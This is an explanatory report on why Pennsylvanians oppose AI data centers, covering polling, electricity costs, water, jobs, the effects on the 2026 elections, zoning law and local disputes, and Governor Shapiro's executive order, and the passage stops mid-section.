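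Other results also suggest that dislike of AI is not the main reason. Only 14 percent of opponents in Gallup's web survey expressed a negative view of AI when asked to explain their opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition rose by 12 points while opinions of AI held steady. According to TechSpot, Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed the polling, concluded that people were responding to "object-level local environmental and economic harms," meaning the direct effects of the projects.

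Evidence is mixed on whether AI users are less opposed to a local data center. Frequent users were almost as opposed as non-users in Annenberg's summer survey, but Clark and Halsey found in December 2025 that moderate and heavy chatbot users were noticeably more supportive than others.

The two views can be reconciled. The institute's own results show that whether people accept a facility depends largely on what they expect it to do for their town, which is close to what Ansolabehere found. Distrust of AI companies could make people doubt promises about jobs, water or bills, in which case even a developer with a good plan would have trouble convincing residents. The evidence supports this explanation better than the broader claim that the opposition has little to do with data centers.

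### Reasons given in Pennsylvania

The most direct evidence from Pennsylvania is an August 2026 survey of a representative sample of the state's adults by the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank that promotes clean energy and criticizes the natural gas industry. The institute has an interest in the result because many of the planned data centers would run on gas.

Young reports that 74 percent of Pennsylvanians expected data centers to raise energy costs, and 54 percent expected moderate or significant harm to the environment. About half also expected more jobs. Before the survey gave them any information, people associated data centers with local opposition, energy use and costs, water and the environment. The sponsor was least able to influence these answers, which closely match the national ones. Some people also expressed hostility to large companies or said that "we just don't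 need it." Neither Quinnipiac's list nor Ansolabehere's five factors would have recorded these responses.

The 74 and 54 percent figures measure what people expected, which may not be why they opposed data centers. Only 65 percent opposed building them, so some of those who expected higher bills must have supported it. The 65 percent figure comes from a question about data centers anywhere in Pennsylvania, not in the respondent's own community.

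### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise the bills of people who live nowhere near them. Pennsylvania is part of a power grid that PJM Interconnection runs across all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Customers on this grid pay power plants for the electricity they generate and also for being available when demand is highest. PJM sets the price of this availability, called "capacity," by auction.

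Before each auction, PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, including demand from data centers that are still under construction. It then accepts offers from plant owners, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity. The most expensive accepted offer largely determines the price, which is the same for every accepted plant. When data centers raise the forecast, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and the higher price applies to all the capacity it buys. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to homes and businesses.

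The capacity price for most of the region was $28.92 per megawatt per day in the year from June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the following year, when Quinnipiac conducted its February poll, and to $329.17 in the year from June 2026. The last figure would have been higher without a cap that Shapiro pressed PJM to adopt. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts when demand peaks, the first increase would raise the cost of capacity from about $1.70 to $16 a month. Bills can rise by less, or later, because many suppliers buy power in advance under fixed-price contracts.

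Data centers were a major cause of these increases, but older power plants were also closing, and PJM had changed how it judged the reliability of the remaining plants. Fuel prices and the upkeep of local power lines also affect bills. Nationally, data centers used about 4.4 percent of electricity, up from 1.9 percent in 2018, and their share could reach 12 percent by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

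A data center can also require new substations and transmission lines. TechSpot reports that customers across the PJM region have often shared the cost of these upgrades, even when a data center made them necessary.

The industry's main reply is that it will cover its own costs. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) describes a "ratepayer protection pledge" by technology companies to secure their own power. How much that helps depends on where the power comes from. A new plant, like the one planned at Homer City, adds to the supply, but Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant commits power that was already being generated, so other customers may need to replace it. Some politicians want more than a pledge. TechRadar reports that Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio and formerly an early advocate of data centers,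 introduced a bill to make operators cover the electricity and water costs they add. Pennsylvania has also written rules on costs.

Developers also argue that a large new customer helps pay for existing power lines, which can lower everyone else's rates. That can happen where the grid has spare capacity, but the argument is weaker in PJM, where high auction prices are a sign that capacity is short.

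Worry about bills is therefore well founded, but it is a better reason to oppose data centers across the region than in one township. If a township turns a developer away and the company builds elsewhere in PJM, the effect on the capacity price is much the same. Its residents would avoid the noise and traffic but still share the cost of capacity.

### Water and noise

Water use is a weaker argument against data centers than electricity use, at least nationally. Fortune puts data centers' water consumption at 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times the 2014 figure. That is about 47 million gallons a day, enough for roughly 155,000 households using 300 gallons each.

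In one month, the Microsoft data center in Iowa that Clark and Halsey described to their respondents used about as much water as seven golf courses, or about 1,200 homes at 300 gallons a day each. The electricity it used that month would have supplied 100,000 homes. Data center operators say worries about water are overblown but concede that worries about electricity are justified.

National totals, however, are a poor guide to the effect on a particular well or stream. A site that draws hundreds of thousands of gallons a day could strain a small rural water system, especially in a dry summer, but might have little effect on a city system. Water use also depends on the cooling method. Evaporative systems use a lot of water, while closed-loop systems recirculate it and use much less but often need more electricity. To judge the risk, a resident would need to know the proposed water source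 and cooling system, which developers do not always disclose early.

AI's water use is also likely to grow. Fortune reports a projection that it could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans by 2030, roughly 2 to 3 percent of the population.

Noise affects far fewer people, because sound fades with distance and the people at risk are those who live close to the site. It comes mainly from cooling equipment, which runs day and night, and from backup generators, which operators must test regularly. The 41 percent of opponents who chose noise from Quinnipiac's list probably included many who would never hear a data center built elsewhere in their community. For the nearest neighbors, though, noise could be the most serious problem. Developers can reduce it with sound barriers, quieter fans and more space between the buildings and the nearest homes, and local governments can set noise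 limits before approving a project.

### Jobs and local taxes

Jobs are the main reason people give for supporting a nearby data center. In Quinnipiac's national poll, 77 percent of supporters chose job creation from a list of three reasons, and in Gallup's web survey 55 percent mentioned jobs without being given a list.

Most of the jobs a data center creates are in construction. Amazon promised Pennsylvania at least 1,250 permanent jobs from an investment of at least $20 billion, or one job for every $16 million. A warehouse or factory costing as much would employ far more people, which helps explain why respondents in the Virginia experiment and Ansolabehere's survey preferred warehouses and factories to data centers.

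TechRadar notes that labor unions have generally taken a different position from local critics. Building unions see the construction jobs themselves as the benefit. A campus can employ electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers for years, and they can move to another site when it is finished. Both sides can be right about the same project, because the workers may come from all over the region, while the neighbors live with the building after the workers leave.

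Americans have become less convinced that data centers help local employment. In January, 25 percent told Pew Research Center that data centers were mostly good for local jobs, and 15 percent said they were mostly bad. By August, the share who said they were mostly bad had risen to 24 percent.

Tax revenue is the industry's strongest argument to local communities, and its best example is Loudoun County in Northern Virginia. Data center taxes have helped nearly double school spending there while homeowners' tax rates have fallen, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans don’t want an AI data centre next door*.

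Loudoun's revenue is a poor guide to what a Pennsylvania township could expect. Much of it comes from a county tax on the expensive computer equipment inside the buildings, which companies replace every few years. Local governments in Pennsylvania can tax the land and buildings but not the equipment. A large campus could still bring a school district far more tax revenue than the farmland it replaced.

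Tax revenue has not ended opposition in Virginia either. Zhang and Siddiki write in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that even northern Virginia residents who have lived near data centers for years are resisting new ones.

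## What the poll could tell about the November 2026 elections

Someone can oppose a nearby data center and still ignore the issue when choosing a governor. An issue's salience is how much it affects that choice. Suppose two Pennsylvanians told Quinnipiac in February 2026 that they would oppose an AI data center in their community. One lives beside a proposed site and will vote for whoever seems most likely to stop it. The other lives in a city with no proposed data center and votes on healthcare. Both are among the 68 percent who said they would oppose one, though data centers are salient only to the first.

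Even the first voter may not change the result. If he usually votes Democratic and the Democrat is the stronger opponent of the project, he votes as he would have anyway. An issue affects the result only when it makes people switch sides, or vote when they would have stayed home.

Quinnipiac did not ask in February how much data centers mattered to people's votes, so that poll alone could not show how the issue would affect the November elections. Later questions give a better idea.

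### How much the issue counted with voters

In July 2026, Quinnipiac University read registered voters a list of eleven issues and asked which, if any, were important in deciding whom to support for governor. Forty-two percent chose AI data centers, which ranked tenth, ahead of only climate change (40 percent). The economy (74 percent) and the cost of living (73 percent) ranked highest. Fifty-one percent of Democrats chose data centers, compared with 44 percent of independents and 34 percent of Republicans.

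Voters could choose as many issues as they liked, and chose about six on average, so 42 percent is a high estimate of the share whose votes data centers might have decided. It may also miss a few of these voters, since 51 percent chose energy costs and some of them could have been thinking of data centers.

In the same poll, 74 percent opposed a local data center, so at least 32 percent of all voters opposed one without calling the issue important to their choice for governor.

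Opinions of Shapiro show the same separation. The table gives July's results in percent.

| | All voters | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of his work as governor | 56 | 23 | 54 | 93 |
| Approve of his handling of AI data centers | 24 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI data centers | 34 | 42 | 34 | 24 |
| Would vote for him | 53 | 10 | 58 | 96 |

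Almost a quarter of Democrats disapproved of how Shapiro was handling data centers, but only 4 percent did not plan to vote for him. At least 20 percent of Democrats must therefore have disapproved and still planned to vote for him. Forty-two percent of voters gave no opinion on his handling of data centers.

Disapproval of what Shapiro was doing was much higher, at 53 percent, among people who followed news about data centers very closely. They made up about a quarter of voters, so roughly 14 percent of all voters were in this group and disapproved. Some of those were Republicans who would have opposed him anyway. His lead over Garrity fell from 18 points in February to 13 in July, but that change is well within the margin of error.

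Emerson College Polling asked about the elections more directly in November 2025. It asked about half of the 2,000 Pennsylvania adults it surveyed how they would react to a candidate who opposed building data centers in the state. Thirty percent said they would be more likely to support the candidate, 24 percent said less likely, and 46 percent said it made no difference. It asked the other half about a candidate who supported building them. Twenty-two percent said they would be more likely to support that candidate, 31 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it made no difference.

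A candidate gained a net 6 points by opposing data centers and lost a net 9 by supporting them. With about 1,000 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error on each net figure is at least 4.5 points, so the advantage was probably real but not large. By the following November it was probably larger, because opposition had grown. But Emerson asked about a candidate with no party, unlike real candidates. People also tend to say that a position makes them "more likely" to support someone they would have voted for anyway.

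### The campaign

The February result was a better guide to what candidates would say than to how people would vote. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every party group, so few candidates had much to gain by defending local data centers. By August, candidates in at least 20 competitive legislative races had taken positions on the issue, according to Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026).

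Shapiro, who had spent the previous year recruiting developers, signed an executive order in August that tightened the state's rules. At the signing he called some developers "predatory" and "greedy" and said that hearing from residents had shaped his view. Garrity replied that he had been the "biggest data center cheerleader in the nation" for 13 months and had changed only because the public objected. His administration had sped up permits for Amazon, and one of her ads claimed it did so because developers had given money to his campaign. Spotlight PA notes that the donors her campaign named were frequent contributors with many other interests before the state.

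Garrity wanted to pause data center development for less than three years. But like Governor Shapiro, she had spoken favorably of AI data centers in the past, and Shapiro used those remarks against her. A voter who cared only about data centers had to weigh Shapiro's new rules and Garrity's promised pause against each candidate's record on the issue.

The state Senate race in the 40th District, around Scranton's suburbs and the Poconos, was the clearest local test. Developers had proposed dozens of data centers there, most of them on six campuses in the borough of Archbald. The Democrat, Brian Wrightson, owned a technology infrastructure company and had once directed emergency services for the Red Cross. He campaigned mainly against data centers and wanted a statewide ban. He argued that small towns were not prepared for the growth or for a data center fire.

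His opponent, the Republican senator Rosemary Brown, announced bills in February to require independent reviews of developers' water plans, commission a study of data centers and stop the rezoning of residential land for them. She had not introduced the bills by 20 August, though she said in a campaign video that she supported a moratorium. Wrightson pointed to a $5,000 contribution she had received from a data center developer. Brown's campaign answered that he had taken money from building unions and from two people whose companies might advise developers.

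*2 PA Senate candidates fight to be the most anti-data-center* (Huangpu, 2026) describes a similar contest in the 24th District, northwest of Philadelphia. The Republican senator Tracy Pennycuick and her Democratic challenger, Chris Thomas, ran many ads across the area accusing each other of being beholden to developers. One ad against Thomas cited his consulting for an engineering firm that had once advised on an Amazon project. His campaign manager said the work was temporary and came years after the firm advised Amazon. A progressive group attacked Pennycuick for backing a bill to speed up permits.

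The vote in these races is hard to interpret. When both candidates oppose data centers, even a voter who cares only about that issue may not know which one to choose. Shortly before the election, Lounsberry (2026) wrote in *Data Centers Are ‘Front and Center’ in Pennsylvania’s Competitive Congressional Elections* that it was still unclear how the issue would affect the results, given the growing opposition in both parties.

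### The results of 3 November

Shapiro won with 60.6 percent of the vote to Garrity's 38.1. His margin was 22 points, up from 15 in 2022. Democrats also kept the state House and won the state Senate 26 seats to 24, giving them the governorship and both chambers for the first time since 1993.

Half of the Senate's 50 seats were up for election, and four Republican senators lost. The table's last column shows how much the Democratic share of the two-party vote (Democratic and Republican votes only) rose from 2022, when voters last filled these seats.

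| District | Democratic winner | Defeated Republican | Result, in percent | Democratic gain since 2022, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | Eileen Albillar | Frank Farry | 51.1–48.9 | 5.2 |
| 16th | Mark Pinsley | Jarrett Coleman | 51.3–48.7 | 5.5 |
| 24th | Chris Thomas | Tracy Pennycuick | 54.3–43.8 | 7.4 |
| 40th | Brian Wrightson | Rosemary Brown | 51.5–48.5 | 6.8 |

Republicans won back one seat, the 36th. Democrat James Malone, who had narrowly won it in a March 2025 special election, lost by 9 points.

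### Whether data centers decided the races

The winners said the issue helped them. The day after the election, Wrightson called data centers "the biggest issue in northeastern Pennsylvania" (Turner, 2026, *Data center disgust played significant role in state Senate flip, winners say*). Newly elected Democrats who had flipped seats also said the issue helped them win, according to *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026, Inside Climate News). Molly Parzen, head of the campaign group Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania, told Rizzo that she had never seen anything as unpopular as data centers in her career.

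What voters told candidates at the door is some evidence, but candidates are poor judges of why they won. A candidate who talks mostly about data centers will hear mostly about data centers, and a winner who wants to regulate them has a strong incentive to say that voters demanded it. These accounts are too weak to support the word "swept" in the headline.

Hashim (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that AI played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The 40th District could well be one of those local races, so the two accounts conflict less over Wrightson than over the Democratic victory as a whole.

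That victory was national. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican seats flipped in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House. Democrats won in unlikely states such as Kansas. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that voters in exit polls were angry about gas and grocery prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption in the Trump administration. Pennsylvanians had similar complaints. By July, 58 percent disapproved of Trump's work as president, and 44 percent said they were worse off financially than a year earlier, up from 36 percent in February.

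Newton nevertheless saw hostility to the technology industry as a second powerful cause, and pointed to Texas, where the Democrat who unseated the governor had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on data centers. Aronoff (2026) made a similar case in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, citing a surprise Democratic win in a New Jersey congressional district. Individual victories like these are weak evidence because Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year, and most of the candidates who opposed data centers would have gained votes whatever they said about the issue.

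An exit poll supports this side more strongly. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters told NBC that data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. This makes it unlikely that few people cared. However, the figure is not for Pennsylvania, and a voter can have several major factors and still vote for their usual party.

#### Comparing the Senate districts

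The Senate results allow a rough test. If Republicans were losing votes over data centers where developers wanted to build, Democrats should have gained more in those districts than elsewhere.

Both parties ran candidates in 17 of the 25 districts in both 2022 and 2026. The Democratic share of the two-party vote rose in all 17, by a median of 6.4 points. Adding 6.4 points to the 2022 Democratic share in each district flips exactly four Republican seats, the 6th, 16th, 24th and 40th. The median gain was therefore enough to produce all four defeats without any special effect in those districts.

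In the 40th District, which has dozens of proposed data centers, Democrats gained 6.8 points, only 0.4 above the median. The gains typically differed by a point or two, so that excess means little. There was no obvious regional effect either. In the neighboring 20th District, Republican senator Lisa Baker's vote share fell by 6.3 points, and she still won by 23 points.

The comparison could hide a modest effect in the 40th. Brown won an open seat in 2022 and ran as a sitting senator in 2026, which usually helps a candidate. Four other Republicans in the comparison were in the same position, and Democrats gained an average of 6.2 points against them. The Democratic gain in the 40th was 0.6 points above that average, which is still a small difference. Brown's support for a moratorium may also have reduced any effect.

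Turnout offers Wrightson's side a little more support. The number of votes for the two main parties fell in 13 of the 17 districts, with a median change of about −4 percent, but rose by almost 1 percent in the 40th. It fell in the other three districts that Democrats flipped, although those races were also competitive. Anger about data centers could explain the increase in the 40th, but so could population growth or a better-organized campaign, and one district is not enough to separate these explanations.

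A larger limitation is that this test can detect only an extra effect in districts with many projects. If data centers hurt Republicans statewide, because voters everywhere linked them to Trump or to higher electric bills, that effect would already be part of the 6.4 points. A full comparison would also need a count of projects in every district. Precinct results would be even more useful, since they would show whether Brown lost more ground in Archbald than in similar boroughs without a proposed site.

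#### The governor's race

Data centers did not decide the race for governor. Shapiro had done more than any other Pennsylvania politician to attract them, and he won by over a million votes. He carried Montour County, which he had lost in 2022, despite the dispute there over land for Amazon. In Quinnipiac's October poll, a majority of likely voters expected data centers to do the state more harm than good, but the same voters preferred Shapiro by 25 points.

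The issue might still have hurt Shapiro. His share of the two-party vote rose by 3.8 points from 2022, less than Democrats gained in most of the Senate districts. But he had less room to improve. In 2022 he beat Doug Mastriano by 15 points while Republican candidates for the state Senate won a majority of the vote, which means many people who usually voted Republican had already voted for him. His executive order and Garrity's past remarks also made it harder for voters to punish him by voting for her.

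#### Affected and unaffected districts

Christopher Borick, the Muhlenberg College pollster, told Spotlight PA in August that data centers might not be a top reason to choose a candidate, or to vote at all, for people less directly affected by projects. But he expected the issue to be "very impactful" in tight races.

The first half of that forecast fits July's ranking of issues and the result for governor. The second half is harder to check, because a very small effect can decide a close race. Wrightson won by 3,009 votes, so Brown would have kept her seat if about 1,500 of his voters, or 1.5 percent of those who voted for either of them, had chosen her instead. An effect that small could not be distinguished from the normal differences between districts. Albillar and Pinsley won by similar margins, 2,625 and 3,221 votes, and if any one of the three had lost, the Senate would have been tied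 at 25–25.

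## Whether local opposition can stop a data center

Local opposition can stop a data center in Pennsylvania, but the number of opponents is rarely enough alone. Officials usually have to approve a project that meets their municipality's written rules, and a developer can challenge a refusal in court. Opponents have the most influence when a site still needs a zoning change, because elected officials are largely free to refuse one. Later, opponents need evidence that the plan breaks a rule or would do unusual harm.

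### The approval process

A large project needs approvals from several bodies, though not every project goes through every step.

| Step | Who decides | Is public opposition a lawful ground for refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, if the site's zoning does not allow data centers | Elected officials of the township, borough or county | Yes, but they cannot keep data centers out everywhere |
| Conditional use | Township supervisors or borough council, after a hearing | No |
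| Special exception or variance | Zoning hearing board | No |
| Land development plan | Supervisors, council or planning commission | No |
| State environmental permits | Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) | No |
| Power connection | The electric utility and PJM, plus the Public Utility Commission for major new lines | No |
| Appeal | County court, then Commonwealth Court | No |

Rezoning is a form of lawmaking, so officials can weigh public opinion as they would on any other local law. Montour County's commissioners did this when they turned down Talen Energy's rezoning request in February 2026. The Monroe County Planning Commission's *Data Center Planning Guide* (July 2026) lists that refusal among the state's data center disputes and notes no confirmed appeal by Talen.

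Officials have much less freedom if the ordinance already allows data centers in a district as a "conditional use". They must then hold a hearing and check the plan against requirements on matters such as noise, height and distance from homes. Under *53 Pa. Stat. § 10603*, part of the state's Municipalities Planning Code, they must decide by "express standards and criteria" in the ordinance. East Rockhill Township's *Conditional Use* tells residents that the township's board can reject an application only if it fails those criteria. Under case law, the one other ground for rejection is proof by objectors that the plan would harm the community more than a project of its kind normally does.

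An engineer's evidence that cooling fans would exceed the noise limit counts for more at a conditional-use hearing than a petition with thousands of names. Under *53 Pa. Stat. § 10913.2*, officials can also approve a project with reasonable conditions.

The land development plan covers details such as roads, drainage and utilities. If the plan meets the municipality's ordinance, officials have to approve it.

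The DEP judges a project's effects on air and water under environmental law. It holds public meetings, such as one it scheduled for January 2026 on Project Gravity, a proposed data center in Archbald (Pennsylvania DEP's *DEP to Host Informational Public Meeting for “Project Gravity” Data Center*, 2025). Residents can point out environmental problems at these meetings, but the agency cannot refuse a permit because a project is unpopular.

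Local disputes can still delay a power connection. In Luzerne County, PPL Electric Utilities applied to build a transmission line that would reportedly serve a data center. A May 2026 filing urged the Public Utility Commission to deny the application for now because the project's zoning was still in court, according to the Monroe County Planning Commission.

Judges who hear an appeal do not ask whether the public wanted the project. In *Allerand Recovery Holdings, LLC v. The Borough Council* (Wallace, 2026), decided in June, the Commonwealth Court upheld a borough council's 4–1 refusal of a drug and alcohol treatment center. Wallace wrote that if the county court takes no new evidence, the council's findings of fact stand as long as a reasonable person could accept the evidence for them. Judges also give "considerable deference" to a council's reading of its own ordinance, although they decide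 questions of law afresh. A refusal with detailed findings is therefore much harder to overturn than one based on the opposition voiced at a meeting.

### The rule against exclusionary zoning

A municipality cannot keep data centers out just by banning them or leaving them out of its zoning. For decades, Pennsylvania courts have held that a municipality must generally allow every lawful land use somewhere within its borders. The rule developed through cases about quarries and housing. In *Appeal of Girsh* (1970), the state Supreme Court held that a township had to provide for apartments. In *Fernley v. Board of Supervisors* (1985), it held that once a challenger proves a total ban on a legitimate use, the municipality must show that the ban protects public health, safety, morals and general welfare.

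A township can also break the rule by allowing a use but leaving little or no land for it. In *Surrick v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1977), a township had limited apartments to a business district covering about 1.14 percent of its land, much of it already developed. The court ruled that this was less than the township's fair share. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2024) describes a similar challenge by a billboard company, which argued that a township's setback and location requirements left nowhere to put a billboard. A developer could make the same argument if a township required data centers to be so far from homes that no available site qualified.

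Municipalities can still set reasonable standards for data centers and confine them to suitable districts. Those that plan jointly can also share the obligation to allow them, because the Planning Code does not require every municipality to allow every use if the joint plan provides for that use within a reasonable area. A group of rural townships could therefore direct data centers to one industrial site among them.

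A developer who thinks an ordinance is exclusionary can challenge its validity and propose an amendment to correct it. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents landowners and developers, warns in *Pennsylvania Doesn't Need a Data Center Moratorium* that if a municipality makes no realistic provision for a use, a court may provide for it instead, and the municipality could lose much of its control over where the data center goes. The Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Data Centers and Gas-Fired Power Plants* reports that many places developers are targeting have no rules on data centers, and that developers have used validity challenges, or the threat of them, to intimidate municipalities.

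Local officials cannot declare a moratorium to gain time. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the state Supreme Court struck down a township's one-year freeze on new development. The Planning Code does let a municipality declare its own zoning invalid and take up to 180 days to correct it. During that time, the municipality does not have to consider landowners' competing amendments on the same issue. The corrected zoning must allow data centers somewhere, so opponents can only influence where they go.

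Developers have lost some early challenges over data centers. Hazle Township, in Luzerne County, refused land development approval for a 15-building campus, and the developer appealed. A county judge reportedly denied the appeal in mid-2026 because the developer could follow the ordinance's existing procedure for uses it did not name. In Dickson City, near Scranton, the council passed an ordinance in February 2026 that allowed data centers, but not on the terms the developer wanted. The zoning hearing board unanimously rejected the developer's challenge in May, and the case went to county court, according to WVIA's *Dickson City Zoning Board upholds ordinance governing data centers in the borough* (2026). Neither ruling binds courts in other counties.

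Residents can challenge ordinances too. In Tobyhanna Township, in the Poconos, a group argues that new zoning unlawfully benefits a single landowner. But challenges can fail if they come too late. In June 2026 a judge dismissed residents' appeals against a data center in East Whiteland Township, near Philadelphia, calling one of them "frivolous". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the residents were contesting approvals from 2018 and 2024, long after the deadline. By then the developers were preparing the site for construction.

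### Local cases with different outcomes

#### Springdale: approval with conditions

In December 2025 the borough council in Springdale, northeast of Pittsburgh, approved a data center with 19 conditions. Borough manager Terry Carcella read a statement saying the application clearly complied with the borough's ordinances, which made approval "mandatory and not discretionary." TribLive reported that outside lawyers had told the borough the developer would very probably win an appeal.

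One condition required a community benefits agreement, a binding contract in which a developer promises money or other help to the host community. In late February 2026, the borough was preparing to negotiate the agreement with a consultant's help and a $100,000 foundation grant (Engel, 2026). By approving the project with conditions, Springdale gained some influence over how the data center would operate, which the borough might have lost in court.

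#### Archbald: refusals and appeals

Archbald's council rejected two large data center campuses in 2026, and developers are contesting both decisions. On 27 March it denied Project Scott, a plan for 18 buildings. According to WVIA (2026), the borough's solicitor wrote that the record was incomplete because the developer had presented only two witnesses and other parties had not been able to give evidence.

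The developer appealed and claimed that the project already had approval. Under the Planning Code, an application can count as approved if officials miss the deadline for a hearing or a decision. Audacy notes that opponents can contest such a claim in court. *Legal Status*, a list of court cases kept by the residents' group Stop Archbald Data Centers, shows that opponents filed an appeal against the claim on 1 September. If the developer's claim succeeds, a missed deadline will override the council's unanimous vote.

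The council took longer over Wildcat Ridge, a 14-building campus on 578 acres. At the eighth hearing, in August, the developer's lawyer asked six of the seven council members to step aside, arguing that they were biased (WVIA, *Data center developer wants majority of Archbald council to recuse themselves*, 2026). They refused, and the final hearing was held on 9 September (Bolus, *Archbald borough council decides against recusal, listens to final testimony*, 2026). The council unanimously rejected the project on 21 October (Bolus, *Archbald council unanimously denies zoning for hyperscale data center campus in borough*, 2026).

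The treatment center case helps explain the request. One council member's wife lived across the street from the center and had opposed it, but the applicant did not ask during the hearings that he step aside. The Commonwealth Court ruled that the applicant had waited too long to complain of bias. Wildcat Ridge's developer raised the issue in August, which kept it available for an appeal.

Council members deciding a conditional use application have to act like judges, and due process requires them to avoid even the appearance of bias. A candidate who promises to block a particular data center could therefore give its developer a reason to challenge the council's vote later.

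The developer appealed to Lackawanna County Court on 19 November, according to *Data center developer appeals Archbald Borough Council's decision to deny zoning* (Bolus, 2026). Opposition in Archbald has so far delayed both projects, but the courts will decide whether it stops them.

East Vincent Township's supervisors unanimously rejected the Pennhurst data center on 21 May after deciding that the application did not fully meet the zoning criteria. Residents had campaigned against it for months, and the developer said it would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

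#### Plymouth Township: no decision yet

Brian O'Neill wants to put a 2-million-square-foot AI data center in ten buildings of a closed steel mill in Plymouth Township, near Philadelphia. He withdrew his first application in November 2025 after a lawyer for the mill's owner said O'Neill had no standing to seek zoning approval (More Than The Curve's *O’Neill withdraws zoning application for proposed data center in Conshohocken*).

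By July 2026 he had applied again and was challenging the township's zoning ordinance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Montco data center fight, local officials say a developer has ‘bullied’* (2026) reports that the township council's chair accused him of bullying local officials, which he called a "bold-faced lie." WHYY's *Plymouth Township, Conshohocken-area residents shout, boo, as hearing for data center begins* describes a crowd repeatedly interrupting the first hearing on the new application with boos and shouts.

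The zoning hearing board was still hearing the case on 12 October, when neighbors raised concerns about noise and emissions (Wilson, 2026, *Plymouth Township data center plan draws neighbor concerns over noise, emissions*). The mill is about a mile from downtown Conshohocken, a separate borough. Many Conshohocken residents would probably count the site as part of their community if a pollster asked, but Plymouth, not their borough, makes the zoning decision.

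#### Olyphant and Clifton: settlements

A municipality can also settle with a developer while residents still object. In 2026, Olyphant, a borough next to Archbald, declared its own zoning invalid because it excluded data centers. A firm linked to the businessman Charles DeNaples went to court to overturn that declaration and make the borough honor an earlier vote on a data center amendment.

On 17 November, Olyphant's council voted 5–2 to settle with ERCOR Triboro, the developer of the Project Triboro campus. It also accepted a community benefits agreement worth $101 million. *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (Bolus, 2026) reports that residents urged the council to reject the deal, which leaves out the local school district. The borough has a little over 5,000 people, so the agreement is worth nearly $20,000 per resident. Opposition may have strengthened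 the council's bargaining position, but it did not keep the project out.

Clifton Township, southeast of Scranton, settled in January with a developer who had claimed that the township's zoning excluded data centers. The supervisors unanimously accepted a smaller campus with buildings taller than local rules allowed, although 24 people spoke against the deal. WVIA's *Clifton Twp. Supervisors settle with data center developer, residents promise litigation* (2026) reports that opponents planned to sue. A county judge heard challenges to the settlement later that month.

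These cases show that equally unpopular projects can have different outcomes, depending on the ordinance, the evidence and whether officials are willing to risk a lawsuit. They are not a representative sample, because disputes attract more coverage than uncontested approvals.

Many proposals may also fail for reasons unrelated to local opposition, so a cancellation does not always mean that opponents stopped the project. When Shapiro signed his executive order in August, more than 100 data centers had reportedly been proposed in the state, but the DEP had permit applications for only 20. The order describes most proposals as "speculative in nature" because no company had agreed to use them.

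### State policy before August 2026

The Shapiro administration's PA Permit Fast Track Program, created in 2024, sped up state permits for selected projects, and data centers could qualify. The GRID standards from Shapiro's February budget address also offered faster permits, but only to developers who met them. The administration published the full standards on 27 May, and compliance remained voluntary.

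Shapiro also wanted the standards in law. He said the state House had passed them with votes from both parties, but the Republican-controlled Senate would not hold a vote. According to Power Magazine, he said at the August signing that this left him with "no other option" but executive action.

### What the executive order requires

*Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) took effect on 18 August 2026. Its main rules apply to data center projects with a peak demand of more than 25 megawatts, and it sets out two ways for these projects to get environmental permits.

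| | Developer commits to GRID | Developer does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal commitment | Signs a consent order with the DEP | None |
| When the DEP starts its review | Can start before local approval | Only after local approval and any necessary water authorizations |
| When the DEP issues permits | One at a time, after local approval | Only after it has reviewed every application for the project |
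| State programs with deadlines for permit decisions | Eligible, but the clock starts after local approval | Not eligible |

Developers on either path must also show that their project fits the local comprehensive plan, which sets out a community's goals for land use.

A developer can refuse the GRID standards and still seek permits through a slower review. The announcement by the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the DEP will review an application only if the developer has committed to GRID and has local approval. The order itself requires the commitment only for the faster review, which can begin before local approval. Developers still have a strong financial reason to comply, because new applicants for the sales tax exemption on computer equipment must meet the standards.

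The order also ended fast-track permitting for data centers and barred state agencies under the governor from signing nondisclosure agreements about them. It requires the DEP to publish a map of proposed projects. Existing data centers must report their energy and water use each year, starting in July 2027.

Gov. Shapiro's order directs a state lawyer to argue before the Public Utility Commission for rules that would make utilities cut power to data centers first in an emergency and make data centers pay the full cost of their service. The commission would have to adopt such rules, so the order's electricity provisions are weaker than some reports suggested. Aton and Marshall (2026), for example, wrote in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that the order calls for both measures.

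#### What power local officials gained

The order makes local approval a condition of state permits, so a developer can no longer obtain those permits while a zoning dispute continues. Aton and Marshall concluded that the order would "effectively halt" new projects that local officials oppose, and Columbia Gorge News (2026) went further and called it veto power. But the order gives officials no new reason to refuse a project, and it states that it does not override existing law. If a court finds that a council wrongly denied approval, the council cannot use the order to block the project anyway.

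The change still helps opponents. A developer who loses a zoning vote now has to win an appeal before getting state permits, and can lose a customer or financing during a long delay. The order has less effect in a municipality without zoning, because officials there have no zoning approval to withhold.

#### Which projects are exempt

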